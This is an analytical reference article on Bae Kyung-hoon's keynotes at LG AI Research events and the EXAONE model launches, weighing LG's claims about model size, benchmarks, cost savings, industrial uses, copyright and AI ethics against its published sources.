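# Bae Kyung-hoon's keynotes at LG's AI Talk Concert and the EXAONE launches, 2021 to 2025

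## LG AI Research and the first EXAONE keynote, December 2021

LG AI Research is the AI laboratory of LG, the South Korean conglomerate whose companies make electronics, chemicals, batteries and displays. It is best known for EXAONE, a family of AI models that it first showed in December 2021. Bae Kyung-hoon ran the laboratory until mid-2025, when he became South Korea's science minister. While he ran it, he was usually the one who explained EXAONE and the plans for it to the public.

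LG set up the institute on 7 December 2020 to secure core AI technology for the whole group, and hired Lee Hong-lak, a University of Michigan professor from the Google Brain research team, as its chief AI scientist (LG, 2020). In *Kyunghoon Bae, Ph.D*, Bae lists a doctorate in computer vision and posts at Samsung Thales, SK Telecom, LG Uplus and then the AI division of LG Sciencepark, the group's research campus. Jo (2025) reported in *LG aims for global AI elite with next-gen Exaone platform* that Lim Woo-hyung and Lee succeeded Bae as co-presidents in July 2025.

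The LG AI Talk Concert is the institute's public event for presenting research, models and plans. The known concerts are these:

- 17 May 2021, online. Bae set out the plan for a "super-giant" AI, in the account of LG AI Research.
- 14 December 2021, on YouTube. Bae gave the keynote and unveiled EXAONE.
- 8 December 2022, online. Bae spoke for the institute in LG's *초거대 AI ‘엑사원’, 산업 현장 난제 해결사로 나섰다* (2022).
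- 19 July 2023. Bae did so again, with EXAONE 2.0, in LG's *초거대 멀티모달 AI ‘엑사원(EXAONE) 2.0’ 공개* (2023).
- 22 July 2025, Seoul. Lim and Lee Hong-lak led the event, as described in LG AI Research's *AI for industrial sites evolves into the EXAONE Ecosystem!* (2025).

The May 2021 event did take place. Jeong (2021), in *LG AI Research Institute to Hold '1st Anniversary Talk Concert'*, described the earlier concerts as internal quarterly seminars and the December one as an external event. Yet LG used the May seminar to announce a large investment, and the Korean press covered it. No record of a 2024 concert has been found, even though LG (2023) had called the concert an annual event. Bae did speak at a conference on 21 November 2024, but *LG AI Insight 2024 On-Site Report* (LG AI Research, 2024) describes it as open to employees of LG affiliates.

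LG's announcements use several technical terms. Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of the model's size. A multimodal model handles more than one kind of data, such as text and images. Inference means running a trained model to produce an answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks for comparing models. The state of the art, or SOTA, is the best result on a benchmark at a given time. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

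### What LG announced

LG published two accounts of the December concert, a Korean press release and a longer English recap, which sometimes disagree. Neither is a transcript. The Korean release quotes Bae only on his ambitions (LG, 2021). He wanted the institute to keep taking on hard problems and to build the expert AI that customers need, and he promised closer ties with universities and access for outside partners. The figures and comparisons are LG's own, although its English recap places several of them in the keynote (LG, 2021).

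EXAONE is short for "EXpert Ai for everyONE". Exa is also the prefix for a one followed by eighteen zeros. Lee (2021), in *LG unveils multimodal ‘supergiant AI’ with unprecedented parameters*, reported that Bae pointed this out in the keynote as a sign of how much data the machine could process. LG added that all the words people have ever used would come to five exabytes. EXAONE's own text, at a generous ten bytes for each of its 600 billion units, would fill six terabytes, about a millionth as much.

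The "expert" in EXAONE's name goes back to the May concert, where LG AI Research argued that deep learning could beat the average person at some tasks but not the best people. It said no self-driving system could outdo a Formula 1 driver, and no chatbot could talk better than a renowned psychiatrist. The institute therefore aimed for AI above the top "1% of human experts" in several fields at once. By December LG planned to make EXAONE a "top 1%" expert in practically every field, including manufacturing, research, education and finance. LG did not name an exam or a group of specialists for measuring the 1%.

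In 2021, "top 1%" was a goal for EXAONE, despite what the headline of the release suggested. *To Form a Super-Giant AI Ecosystem, Expert AI Alliance Begins* (2022), which LG published ten weeks after the keynote, compares EXAONE to a college student who has finished the general elective courses and says it "still has more things to learn" before it can count as expert AI.

LG distinguished EXAONE from its rivals mainly by language. It wrote that OpenAI's GPT-3 had learned English and that other Korean developers were concentrating on Korean, while EXAONE understood and used both like a native speaker. Asia Economy's *The Global Race to Develop Mega-scale AI* partly supports the claim about Korean developers, describing HyperCLOVA, the model of the internet company Naver, as optimised for Korean. But LG gave no test score for "native" fluency. The closest results in the English recap are first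 places in two reading comprehension contests, KorQuAD in Korean and SQuAD in English. LG credits these to the institute's work on machine reading and does not present them as EXAONE results.

Bae also reviewed the institute's first year, which LG summed up as 18 papers at leading AI conferences and 18 industrial problems solved for LG companies, with more than 25 planned for 2022. Outsiders can check the papers, which the conferences publish. The count seems generous, because the music-composing system LG gave as an example appears in the English recap as a workshop paper, and workshops usually have a lower bar than the main conference. The industrial problems are harder to judge. They included a model for predicting targets for personalised cancer treatment, a chatbot that finds answers in documents, and quality inspection by unsupervised learning (training without labelled examples of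 defects). In Korean, LG called the last of these a world first in commercial use, but in English it said the institute was "now preparing for commercialization" of what looks like the same technique.

### The three-stage roadmap

LG presented EXAONE as the start of an "ecosystem" that would grow in three steps. In the first, LG companies would get access through an API, an interface that lets other software call the model. LG wrote that the companies were already applying it to customer service chatbots and to the search for new materials, where EXAONE was to read about 20 million chemistry documents from the past hundred years.

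LG next planned a global alliance with companies in finance, fashion, retail and education. Such partners worry about handing over their data, and LG said it had developed a method called EXAONE-Tuning to address this. It launched the alliance, named the Expert AI Alliance, on 22 February 2022 with 13 founding members. Five were part of LG, including the institute itself, and the other eight included Google, Elsevier, Shutterstock and Woori Bank. LG promised partners 39 APIs in the first half of that year, for tasks from summarising to image generation.

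LG was vaguest about the last step, access for the general public. It wrote only that it was considering ways to open up the technology so that a few companies would not monopolise it, and it gave no date. Researchers could download a small EXAONE model from August 2024. LG introduced a chatbot for people outside the company at the 2025 concert, three and a half years after the keynote. LG AI Research wrote that the chatbot, ChatEXAONE Beta, was for general users, but Jo reported that only enterprise or business accounts could use it. LG has since closed the service.

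### How large was the model?

In the Korean release, LG stated that EXAONE had about 300 billion parameters, the most of any model in Korea. In the English recap, LG wrote that the institute had finished training models of 1.3, 13, 39 and 175 billion parameters and that "it is currently learning 300 billion parametric models". The Korean release lists the same four sizes as steps in the research but does not state whether the 300-billion-parameter model had finished training. LG also wrote in the recap that the engineers who built the inference software had studied how to load models of "up to 175 billion" parameters, which also suggests that the largest model was unfinished.

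The largest finished EXAONE on the day of the keynote was therefore probably the 175-billion-parameter version, the same size as GPT-3. Naver's HyperCLOVA was larger, with 204 billion parameters, so LG held the Korean record only if a model still in training counts.

One later statement suggests that the institute finished the larger model. In *국내 최초 오픈소스 AI ‘엑사원(EXAONE) 3.0’ 공개* (2024), LG described cutting model size to 3%. The small model it released that day has 7.8 billion parameters, which is 2.6% of 300 billion but 4.5% of 175 billion, so that percentage fits the larger figure better. This evidence is thin and does not show whether training ended or how well the model performed. Bae's list of selected publications includes a paper on EXAONE 3.0 but none on the 2021 language model.

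In May 2021, LG AI Research planned to launch a model with 600 billion parameters, more than three times the size of GPT-3, in the second half of the year. Shim's *LG to invest $100m to build massive computer system for AI development* and Jeong's *Koo Kwang-mo's Bold Bet... LG Invests $100 Million in Developing 'Mega AI'* both reported a further target of a model with trillions of parameters by the first half of 2022. The 300-billion-parameter model in the December headlines was half the size LG had promised for 2021, and the largest model it had finished was less than a third of the promised size. LG mentioned neither target in its December release and gave no reason for the change.

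K-EXAONE 2.0, which LG AI Research released on 31 July 2026, is the first EXAONE model known to exceed 600 billion parameters. It has 750 billion, a count anyone can check by downloading the model. LG AI Research called it the largest model developed in Korea to date.

Parameter counts were a poor way to compare models, and LG was careful to claim only that EXAONE was South Korea's largest. *초거대 AI 트렌드 및 이슈 분석*, a survey from the South Korean state research institute ETRI, lists EXAONE beside larger models from Microsoft and NVIDIA (530 billion parameters), Google (1.6 trillion) and Beijing (1.75 trillion).

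### "World's largest" data

LG wrote that EXAONE had learned from 600 billion units of text and more than 250 million high-resolution images paired with text, and called this training data the largest in the world. The text included research papers, patents and specialist data from LG companies.

LG gave the text figure as 600 billion *malmungchi*, a Korean word for a corpus, or whole body of text. LG cannot have meant 600 billion corpora. It more likely meant words or tokens (the word fragments that models process), but it did not specify, so the figure can't be compared with others.

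LG's image figure does not hold up as a record. A month earlier, the institute's vision researchers had posted *L-Verse* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2021), a paper Bae co-authored. *L-Verse* notes that OpenAI trained its image generator DALL-E on 250 million image-text pairs, the same number that LG now gave for EXAONE. It also cites LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million pairs. LG may have based its claim on text and images together, or only on high-resolution images, but it did not explain and published no list of what the data contained.

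### The image generator

The same paper is the best available check on LG's claim to state-of-the-art image generation. At the concert, LG presented L-Verse as the algorithm in EXAONE that turns text into images and images into text. Its first part compresses a 256-by-256-pixel image into a 32-by-32 grid of codes, each chosen from a set of 8,192, and can rebuild the image from them. The second part is a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, which predicts text and image codes one after another. Each code carries a tag marking it as given or to be generated, and training alternates between text-to-image and image-to-text. One model can therefore write captions and generate images without separate training for each.

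How good was it? For rebuilding existing pictures Kim and colleagues did report the best results among comparable systems. For captions they beat other models trained on the same dataset on four of five measures, though on the fifth they scored 102.2 against a rival's 131.2. Drawing from text, the ability that LG advertised with a hat in the shape of a pumpkin, went less well. The usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. Lower is better. The researchers measured it on sharp images and again after blurring both sets, since models of this type tend to lose fine detail:

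| Model | Sharp images | Slight blur (radius 2) | Heavy blur (radius 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-GAN | 26.0 | 55.9 | 97.0 |
| L-Verse | 45.8 | 35.5 | 29.8 |
| L-Verse, larger dataset | 37.2 | 25.7 | 21.1 |
| DALL-E | 27.5 | 45.5 | 85.0 |
| CogView | 27.1 | 13.9 | 23.6 |

On sharp images, both versions of L-Verse did worse than every other model in this table. They beat most of them only after blurring had removed the detail, which the researchers took as a sign that L-Verse focuses on the objects named in the text. The researchers called their text-to-image results "comparable" to those of other models. "SOTA" is fair for the compression step and most of the caption scores, but not for text-to-image generation.

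L-Verse, as published, was also not the system that LG described at the concert. Its transformer had 500 million parameters, one six-hundredth of EXAONE's advertised size, and the larger of its two text-to-image datasets held 3 million pairs. In the recap, LG credited EXAONE with images of 1024 by 1024 pixels and "the highest FID score". Lower FID scores are better, so LG presumably meant the best score. A larger model with far more data may well have achieved that, and Kim and colleagues expected scale to help. They released their code, so outsiders could test the L-Verse method. For EXAONE, outsiders had a video of it decorating a virtual room for a Christmas party, but LG gave neither the FID figure nor the name of the benchmark, and the API was then open only to LG companies.

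## Expert AI as a product: the 2022 and 2023 concerts

When LG introduced EXAONE, it emphasized the model's size. A year later, at the online concert on 8 December 2022, it gave no parameter count and focused on what the model could do for factories and laboratories. Bae said the role of expert AI was to work with people on humanity's hard problems and create new value for customers. In LG's Korean release, he called the institute's goal "Universal AI", an expert AI that uses the world's knowledge in real time to solve complex problems and help people make the best decision.

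Bae used "universal" as another name for expert AI, so the term sounds broader than what he meant. "In real time" is the harder requirement. A language model's training data ends at some date, so the model has to look up current knowledge, and someone first has to make that knowledge searchable. At the concert, LG presented a system that does this by turning papers and patents, including their formulas, tables and images, into a database without experts preparing the data by hand.

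One component reads drawings of molecules. Older methods described a whole molecule as a single string of text, while LG's identifies each atom and bond. In Korean, LG claimed a hundredfold gain in efficiency over existing models. In its English account, LG (2022) also claimed a hundredfold gain in recognition rate, which is hard to believe because the older models would have had to read fewer than 1% of drawings correctly.

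### The industrial cases of 2022

LG's most ambitious examples were searches through enormous numbers of possible molecules:

- **Cancer vaccines.** A personalised vaccine trains the immune system to attack neoantigens, the abnormal protein fragments that a patient's tumour produces. LG's model predicts suitable ones from the patient's genes and the tumour's mutations.
- **Lithium-sulfur batteries.** These need an electrolyte that nobody had yet optimised. The institute used AI to pick promising solvents from publicly known compounds and was testing them in experiments.
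- **OLED displays.** Researchers look for efficient light-emitting materials among trillions of molecules. LG had a model that predicts how well a molecule emits light, and was synthesising and evaluating the best candidates.

LG wrote in its Korean release that the vaccine model had outperformed existing ones, but in English only that it expected superior performance. In all three cases the institute had a model or a list of candidates, but no product yet. The more modest cases were further along. LG Electronics had begun using AI to forecast weekly demand by country and region, and LG Innotek, which makes camera modules, had cut the time needed to tune its lens-centring process by more than half.

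LG also reported a lighter version of the EXAONE language model that used 63% less GPU capacity than the 2021 model, ran inference 40% faster and beat the state of the art on 15 of 16 Korean-language measures. The measures covered classification, translation, reading comprehension and summarising. LG did not name the tests or the rival systems, and outsiders could not download the model to repeat the tests.

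### EXAONE 2.0

On 19 July 2023 the institute held its concert at LG Sciencepark in Seoul. Bae opened it and presented EXAONE 2.0, and his laboratory heads then demonstrated three platforms built on the model. LG said it had trained EXAONE 2.0 on about 45 million specialist documents, such as patents and papers, and 350 million images, 100 million more than in 2021. It also said it had designed the model to handle both Korean and English because so much specialist writing is in English, although it had already described the first EXAONE as fluent in both.

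LG again gave no parameter count. Amazon's *LG Empowers Global Creative Community with AWS Generative AI* (November 2023) still described EXAONE as a 300-billion-parameter model, which may repeat the 2021 figure. LG now emphasised that customers could choose a model's size, language and type of data, and could run it on their own servers if they worried about leaks.

**Universe** was a menu of language tools in 2022, used to build services such as a bank chatbot. LG then rebuilt it as a conversational system that answers specialists' questions. Bae explained how it works in his slides for a November 2023 forum, *초거대 AI 시대, 신뢰할 수 있는 AI의 경쟁력*. Universe searches a database for documents related to the question, finds evidence in them, reasons from that evidence, and writes an answer that cites its sources down to the paragraph. The most relevant documents and the paragraphs behind the answer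 appear on either side of the screen. LG AI Research's *“Accountability Report on AI Ethics” Released, Highlighting a Year of Progress* traces the approach to QASA, a method for answering questions about scientific articles that the institute presented at a machine learning conference in 2023.

The citations let a specialist check an answer, but they do not guarantee that the cited paragraph supports it. At the concert, Moontae Lee, who led the demonstration, typed in a deliberately garbled question, "What should we study generative AI?" Universe responded to both possible meanings, what to study and why, according to LG AI Research's *LG AI Talk Concert 2023, Large-Scale AI EXAONE 2.0 Unveiled*.

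**Discovery** is for chemists and biologists. LG demonstrated it, linked to Universe, on the search for a battery additive with less fluorine. The process runs from old papers to a new molecule:

1. "Deep document understanding" converts papers and patents into a database, including their molecular drawings, charts and tables.
2. The system extracts the molecules, their properties and the experimental conditions.
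3. A design tool proposes new molecular structures with the properties the researcher wants. Bae's slides show a property-prediction model joined to a language model, so that a chemist can ask for these in ordinary words.
4. Another tool predicts what a reaction between molecules will produce.

Sehui Han, the head of the materials laboratory, compared Discovery to a GPS for finding materials and drugs. LG AI Research wrote that it had already commercialised the document reading and was "advancing to" design and prediction. All of these steps happen on a computer, so a chemist still has to make the substance and test the prediction.

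**Atelier** generates pictures from text and text from pictures, and it can caption kinds of objects that were not in its training data. Combined with the language model, it can also write advertising copy from a picture. Given a photograph of a cosmetics set, it wrote copy that promised a radiant glow and praised a "specially formulated blue box package". The copy was fluent, but it applied "specially formulated", a phrase better suited to cosmetics, to the packaging. LG aimed the platform at professional designers and said it had cleared the copyright in the training images.

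### Llama 2 and the choice of business customers

Meta had released Llama 2, a language model that others could download, only hours before the concert. Bae brought up the release himself and said, according to a machine-translated report in The Asia Business Daily (2023), that competition would accelerate as such announcements continued around the world, so LG needed to be different. In his view, nobody had yet used generative AI successfully in industry on a large scale, and LG would try to do so.

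This was also his reason for selling to businesses first. Bae wanted LG's own companies and specialist partners to produce successful cases before customers used the technology directly, and he conceded that it was "not yet complete". The institute had signed commercial contracts that year with Shutterstock, the image library, and Elsevier, the scientific publisher. According to Daum News' *LG touts expertise, reliability of Exaone 2.0* (2023), Bae said that part of Atelier would be open to the public but that it was too early to predict the market's size. Selling to businesses first was sensible for a company that could test the technology in its own factories, but it also made EXAONE's success hard for outsiders to judge, because most of the evidence would come from LG's own companies and customers.

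Bae also claimed that LG was the only company in Korea to have commercialised both a bilingual model and a two-way multimodal one. LG had published almost the same sentence in its preview of the concert, so Bae was using prepared company wording. In its English account of the day, LG instead claimed that the institute was the only Korean company "developing" AI that handles language, images and expert documents.

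How far the claim holds depends on what counts as commercialising. The Asia Business Daily's *LG Unveils First Generative AI Commercial Service* (2023) had reported the launch of LG's captioning service a month earlier, but captioning only turns images into text. Atelier's service for designers had not opened, and the temporary-tattoo printer for which LG Household & Health Care used the institute's image generation went on sale in August, after the concert. LG published no comparison with other Korean developers to support the word "only".

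The second half of Bae's sentence changed in translation. In LG's Korean release, he says the institute "is developing" a top 1% expert AI. Kim's *LG unveils multimodal AI EXAONE 2.0* quotes him as saying that LG had "developed" one, as does the Daum News report. English readers were therefore told that LG had reached a goal Bae described as work in progress.

### How LG seems to have calculated its savings

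LG said that the new language model performed as well as its predecessor at 78% lower cost. It also reported cost savings of 66% for the multimodal model and, in August 2024, 72% for EXAONE 3.0. In each case it gave the change in inference time and memory use. Multiplying the remaining fraction of inference time by the remaining fraction of memory use gives almost exactly the remaining fraction of cost that LG reported. The products and implied savings below are this reference's calculations, and the other numbers come from LG.

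| Model, compared with its predecessor | Time remaining | Memory remaining | Time × memory | Implied saving | Saving LG stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 2.0, language | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.225 | 77.5% | 78% |
| EXAONE 2.0, multimodal | 0.17 | 2.00 | 0.34 | 66% | 66% |
| EXAONE 3.0 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.286 | 71.4% | 72% |

The savings therefore appear to be calculated by multiplying time by memory, rather than taken from actual bills. This is a reasonable estimate of the hardware cost of one answer, since a company that rents half the memory for half the time should pay about a quarter as much. It leaves out electricity, staff and idle machines.

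Myoung-Shin Kim, a policy officer at the institute, put all three generations on one chart in *Ethical Issues Surrounding the Future of AI in Education* (2024). With the 2021 model set at 1, EXAONE 3.0 scores 0.33 for time, 0.20 for memory use and 0.06 for cost, so cost is again roughly time multiplied by memory use. The chart does not give the models' sizes. LG probably did not compare the 7.8-billion-parameter EXAONE 3.0 with a 300-billion-parameter original. At the same precision, the larger model's parameters would take up nearly forty times as much memory, but the chart shows only a fivefold difference.

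The improvement from 2022 to 2023 is also unclear. In 2022, LG reported a 40% rise in speed, which means about 29% less time. EXAONE 2.0 took 25% less time. If LG measured both against the 2021 model in the same way, the 2023 version was slightly slower than the 2022 one.

In July 2023 LG said its new multimodal model cut inference time by 83% and cost by 66% compared with the old one. Four months later, Amazon advertised LG's captioning service, which ran on Amazon's servers, as having 66% lower cost and 83% faster processing than "on-premises infrastructure", meaning a company's own servers. LG may have changed the model and the servers together, or someone may have reused the figures for a different comparison, so it is uncertain how much of the saving came from EXAONE 2.0.

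In its headline for EXAONE 3.0, LG announced "performance" up 56% and cost down 72%, but in the text the 56% is a cut in inference time, as The Korea Times (2024) correctly reported. That cut makes the model about 2.3 times as fast and is not a measure of how good its answers are.

### What became of the three platforms

LG gave launch dates for all three platforms at the 2023 concert, but there is no confirmation that it met any of them in full. Universe was to open to LG's AI researchers and partner universities on 31 July and become a full service for LG staff working on AI in September. In his slides on 1 November, Bae still described a pilot covering 300,000 AI papers. In December LG demonstrated Universe at a conference as a service for AI researchers and said it was preparing versions for chemistry, medicine, law and other fields.

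Atelier was due to reach designers inside and outside LG by the end of September, but the only release that can be confirmed is of its captioning function, which Amazon's cloud marketplace offered from November. LG promised Discovery to its chemists and biologists for the last quarter of the year. Visitors to a government expo in Busan could see it demonstrated that November, according to LG AI Research's *EXAONE*, but this does not show that LG's chemists had it at work. As late as May 2024, The Asia Business Daily's *Using AI for Demand Forecasting and New Drug Development* (2024) described EXAONE's use at LG's main companies as a "pilot deployment".

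At the July 2025 concert, the first after Bae's departure, LG presented different products. LG AI Research's account covers a tool for generating training data, a package for running EXAONE on a company's own servers, and ChatEXAONE, an assistant that more than 50,000 LG office workers were using. It mentions none of the three platforms from 2023. ChatEXAONE had taken over some of Universe's functions, since it too answers questions from documents and the web. It became an official staff service in December 2024, according to LG's *생성형 AI ‘엑사원’ 4개월 만에 새 버전 공개* (2024).

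The institute patented Discovery's core technology, and Financial News' *LG AI Research Registers AI Patent* (2026) reported that the technology could find promising substances dozens of times faster than before. Discovery returned that September as one of the main exhibits at the next concert.

### From 40 months to one day

In 2023 LG forecast that Discovery would reduce more than 10,000 trial syntheses to a few dozen and shorten research and development from 40 months to 5. At the concert on 14 September 2026, LG reported that the institute, working with LG Household & Health Care, had screened 420,000 substances in one day and picked out Rhamsydil, a possible ingredient against hair loss. LG said such a search usually takes 22 months, according to *LG AI Research seeks to address industrial challenges with 'expert' AI models* (Nam, 2026).

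The 2023 forecast of a cut from 40 months to 5, an eightfold improvement, was for research and development. The 2026 figure, a cut from 22 months to a day, is an improvement of about 670 times, but it covers only the search for a candidate, which a computer can do by predicting the properties of one substance after another. The two figures therefore don't show that LG beat its forecast eighty times over. After the search, a company must still make the substance, test whether it works and is safe, turn it into a usable product and manufacture it in quantity. A faster search shortens these steps only by sending fewer bad candidates to the laboratory.

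In July 2026, LG AI Research's *LG Showcases EXAONE's Real-World Industry Impact and Latest AI Research* (2026) reported that Rhamsydil had shown an effect against hair loss and that LG was preparing it for sale. In September, Jo's *LG takes industrial AI from answers to action* (2026) still described it as under development. LG gave no total development time to compare with the promised five months.

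Another example from 2026 was a cooling fluid for AI data centres. In July LG AI Research wrote that it had developed the fluid with GS Caltex, an oil refiner, but in September LG described the work as ongoing. The institute no longer used the three searches from 2022 as its main examples.

To speed up the slow part, LG is building a laboratory in which AI chooses an experiment, robots make and test the substance, and the AI learns from the result before choosing again. The laboratory is due to start work at the end of 2026. If that works, LG will be able to measure how much time the whole cycle saves, including failed experiments.

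### Lim Woo-hyung's version of expert AI

Lim, one of Bae's two successors, kept the term "expert AI" in his 2026 keynote but explained it differently. He said the world already had many general-purpose models that gave excellent answers, while industry needed AI that understood numerous variables and "even the 1 percent of exceptional cases". Bae had used the 1% to mean the best human specialists, but Lim used it to mean the rare events that disrupt a production line. Lim's version is easier to test, because a factory can count the faults a system misses.

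The technology had changed as well. The system LG promoted most for factories, EXAONE Tabular, predicts outcomes from tables of production data and has about 26 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth of the 300 billion that LG advertised in 2021. LG said that Tabular cut the time LG Innotek needed to adapt a model to changed production conditions by 85%. LG Innotek used to collect at least 14 days of data for retraining and now needs at most 50 hours. Going from 14 days to 50 hours is a reduction of 85%, so LG's figure probably measures the time spent waiting for data. LG did not report how many defects the system prevented. Its one outside result was Tabular's second place overall on TabArena, a public leaderboard for models of this kind.

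LG continued to favor business customers after Bae left to lead the science ministry. It now offered its industrial models to companies outside the group, even to its rival Samsung Electronics, but would not disclose a sales target. The institute also continued to work on general-purpose models. It was developing K-EXAONE 3.0 for a ministry project, and Lim wanted to turn that model into an expert AI for industry too.

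The larger change is in what LG wants expert AI to do. Bae's Universal AI would help people make decisions. In *임우형 LG AI연구원장 “AI 경쟁, 성능만으론 안돼…전문가 AI로 승부수”* (2026), the reporter Jang Yu-mi quotes Lim describing a factory where people set production targets and quality standards, and an AI "orchestrator" makes the plans and runs the plant. Speakers at the same concert were more cautious about the automated laboratory. Park Je-seop of LG Chem called for safety standards for hazardous substances and a system for recording exceptions, and researchers were to keep the final decision.

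## What Bae said about trustworthy and responsible AI

The fullest known statement of Bae's views on trustworthy AI is a lecture he gave on 1 November 2023 at the Global HR Forum, a South Korean conference. The surviving slides show the order of his argument and his examples, but not what he said aloud. The title translates as "The competitiveness of trustworthy AI in the age of super-giant AI". As the title suggests, Bae treated trust largely as something AI needed before industry could use it.

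Bae began by saying that GPT can also stand for "general-purpose technology", one that changes production in every industry, as steam power and electricity did. He expected AI to raise productivity and lower costs, but also to widen the gaps between and within countries and to threaten jobs. He expected this industrial revolution to take a single generation, whereas earlier ones had taken several.

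Bae then gave reasons for the excitement about generative AI. His slides included a forecast of a new $7 trillion market over ten years and a quote from the head of Replit, a company that sells AI coding tools, about productivity gains of up to 200 times. He went on to ask whether the generative AI available at the time was good enough for industrial use.

### Data, hallucination and copyright

Bae's first concern was that people in medicine and makers of displays, chips and batteries wanted AI but had too little data they could trust. Some fields had few digital records, and some kept their data closed for security reasons. Where data was available, users still had to work out which sources to trust.

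Bae illustrated unreliable answers with two cases from 2023. A US court had fined lawyers at Levidow, Levidow & Oberman $5,000 for filing a brief with citations that ChatGPT had invented. The New Zealand supermarket chain PAK'nSave had launched a chatbot that turned lists of ingredients into recipes, and it suggested rice with bleach and a drink containing ammonia. Unlike the invented citations, these recipes resulted from a failure to reject dangerous ingredients, which Bae's slide described as a lack of filtering for harm.

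Bae listed several copyright disputes. The largest was the photo agency Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI over the alleged use of more than 12 million pictures. Bae valued the suit on his slide at 2,300 trillion won, or about $1.8 trillion. That matches 12 million pictures at $150,000 each, the most that US law allows for deliberate infringement of one work. The sum is therefore better read as a theoretical maximum than as an estimate of Getty's losses. Bae also cited suits against OpenAI by the novelist George R. R. Martin and other writers, and against OpenAI and Meta by the comedian Sarah Silverman.

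### LG's products as the answer

Every failure and lawsuit on these slides involved another company's AI. Bae then presented Atelier, Universe and Discovery as the remedy.

He had made much the same case at the July 2023 concert. Daum's *LG's Exaone 2.0 AI aims to be among the top 1 percent* quotes him as saying that AI was now fluent but fell short of what workplaces needed, because its answers were not credible, it cost too much and data might leak. LG offered evidence of varying quality on each point.

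For credibility, LG had Universe's citations and the published research behind them. In its accounts of the concert, LG did not say how often Universe gave false answers, with or without the citations. On his November slide, Bae promised only to reduce hallucination, but the Daum report said readers did not have to worry about it. The lawyers in Bae's example could have used citations to look up the cases, but citations would not have stopped the recipe bot. None of his three product slides mentions a filter for harmful answers.

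LG supported its cost claims only with savings it had calculated itself. Its answer on leaks was more convincing because it did not depend on how well the model performed. A customer that ran EXAONE on its own servers, or in the private cloud LG offered, could keep its confidential documents to itself. It would still have to control which employees could see what the model had learned from those documents.

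LG AI Research made the boldest claim in its account of the July concert, writing that "we resolved all copyright and privacy issues before proceeding with training". The institute was not quoting Bae, but he went about as far on copyright in his November slide, which guaranteed "copyright-free" output from Atelier.

LG had some evidence to support this for images. In a letter to the US senator Mark Warner, LG AI Research (2024) said it had trained on images licensed from picture libraries including Shutterstock and IMAGO. Licensing training images lowers the risk of a lawsuit like Getty's, but it does not guarantee that a generated picture will never resemble someone's protected design, so Bae's promise went further than the evidence. LG said only that it had obtained the 45 million papers, patents and other documents through partnerships, and did not explain how it had checked them for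 personal data.

The institute's later work makes the "all" in its 2023 claim about EXAONE 2.0 harder to accept. In 2024 it reviewed more than 70 of its AI projects for ethical problems and found 229 potential risks, according to LG AI Research's *Responsible AI*. Data accounted for 46% of them, mainly copyright and the privacy of sensitive information, and the institute admitted it had not resolved every issue. The review covered different projects, so it does not disprove the 2023 claim, but it does show that the institute still found such problems when it expanded its reviews from a pilot to every project.

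The institute also built an AI tool that examines each training dataset from 18 legal angles and assigns it one of seven risk levels. *LG AI Research’s 2025 Ethical Priorities*, published by IEEE SA, a standards body that works with LG, reports that LG's automated data tracing was 81% accurate and 45 times faster than human review. At that accuracy, it can help lawyers decide where to look first, but it gets about one case in five wrong.

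### The policy slide

Bae ended the lecture with public policy. Under the title "Trustworthy AI for everyone", his last main slide made three proposals:

- **Prevent misuse.** Policy should stop researchers and users from abusing AI, and should make sure that the general public benefits from it.
- **Settle conflicts.** As AI spreads, the interests of different groups will clash, and someone has to mediate. Bae's test for these decisions was the national interest and the benefit to users.
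- **Protect people who lose work.** Bae called this the "3R" policy: retraining, reducing working hours and redistributing income.

Bae added that support for innovation and work on ethics were both necessary. By ethics he meant reliability, inclusion, safety and fairness, among other things.

The 3R policy combines three ways of dealing with unemployment. Retraining moves people into jobs that still exist, shorter hours share the remaining work among more people, and redistribution supports those who still earn less. On his slide, Bae does not say who would pay or estimate how many jobs AI would eliminate. If hours fall, employers bear the cost unless wages fall too, in which case workers do.

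His test for settling conflicts also covers only the nation and the users of AI. It leaves out the writers and photographers from his copyright slide, who were suing because they had not agreed to take part. A mediator who followed the test strictly could rule against these creators whenever users gained enough.

The slide also complicates Bae's usual message about work. In May 2023 he told a business forum that AI "is not a technology that replaces humans", according to Asia Economy's translated article *Baek Gyeonghun, LG AI Director* (2023), which garbles his name. In August 2024 he wrote much the same about LG's expert AI in *Toward Expert AI*, a signed essay for LG AI Research. But a country needs a 3R policy only if people lose jobs to AI. Both can be true, since a tool that helps each specialist do more may let a company employ fewer of them. Bae did not explain this in the essay or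 on the slides.

### The AI ethics principles

LG had made formal commitments on ethics before the lecture. On 24 August 2022 it published five principles for everyone at LG who develops or uses AI. In the English version, LG AI Research's *LG Presents ‘AI Ethics Principles’ for Trustworthy AI Research*, they are:

- **Humanity:** AI should benefit people and society and respect human rights.
- **Fairness:** it should respect diversity and avoid unfair discrimination based on personal characteristics.
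- **Safety:** it should work safely and robustly, and LG should anticipate and respond to potential risks.
- **Accountability:** the people who develop and use AI should have clear roles, and the AI should operate as humans intend.
- **Transparency:** customers should be able to understand how the AI works, and LG should manage its algorithms and data by set standards.

In the Korean release, LG (2022) used sex, age and disability as examples to explain fairness. It also promised a permanent safety-checking system of "global" standard, but did not name the standard. LG stressed that the principles were not regulations to restrict researchers. Bae said more generally that people would judge AI's value differently depending on how they saw and used it, and that LG would keep studying how humans and AI could coexist.

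LG set up a task force to train staff and look for ethical problems during research. It also planned to form a working group of ten LG companies by the end of the year and to have guidelines for each field of AI by 2023. Two research projects showed what the principles might mean in practice. One was a filter for hateful language that considers the whole sentence, not just single words. The other was explainable AI, which gives reasons for its results. In factory inspections, for instance, it shows the operator why it rejected an item.

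At the December 2022 concert, the institute described its research on fairness, safety and responsible AI. LG covered this in one sentence at the end of its press release and reported no results.

In January 2024, LG AI Research gave the first detailed account of how LG applied the principles. It described a three-step review in which experts look for possible ethical problems in a project, rank them by how dangerous and hard to solve they are, and check at the end that the team has dealt with them. In a staff survey that year, employees rated the institute's practice of the principles at 4.2, up from 3.8 in 2023, and the need for AI ethics at 4.6. The institute took the rise as a sign that its efforts were working, though the survey measured only its own staff's opinions.

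Bae also took part in LG's work with UNESCO. According to LG (2023), he attended the signing of a letter of intent on AI ethics three weeks after his lecture. LG (2024) reported that LG and UNESCO agreed in May 2024, during the AI Seoul Summit, to create a free online ethics course by the end of 2025.

### Red-teaming EXAONE 3.0

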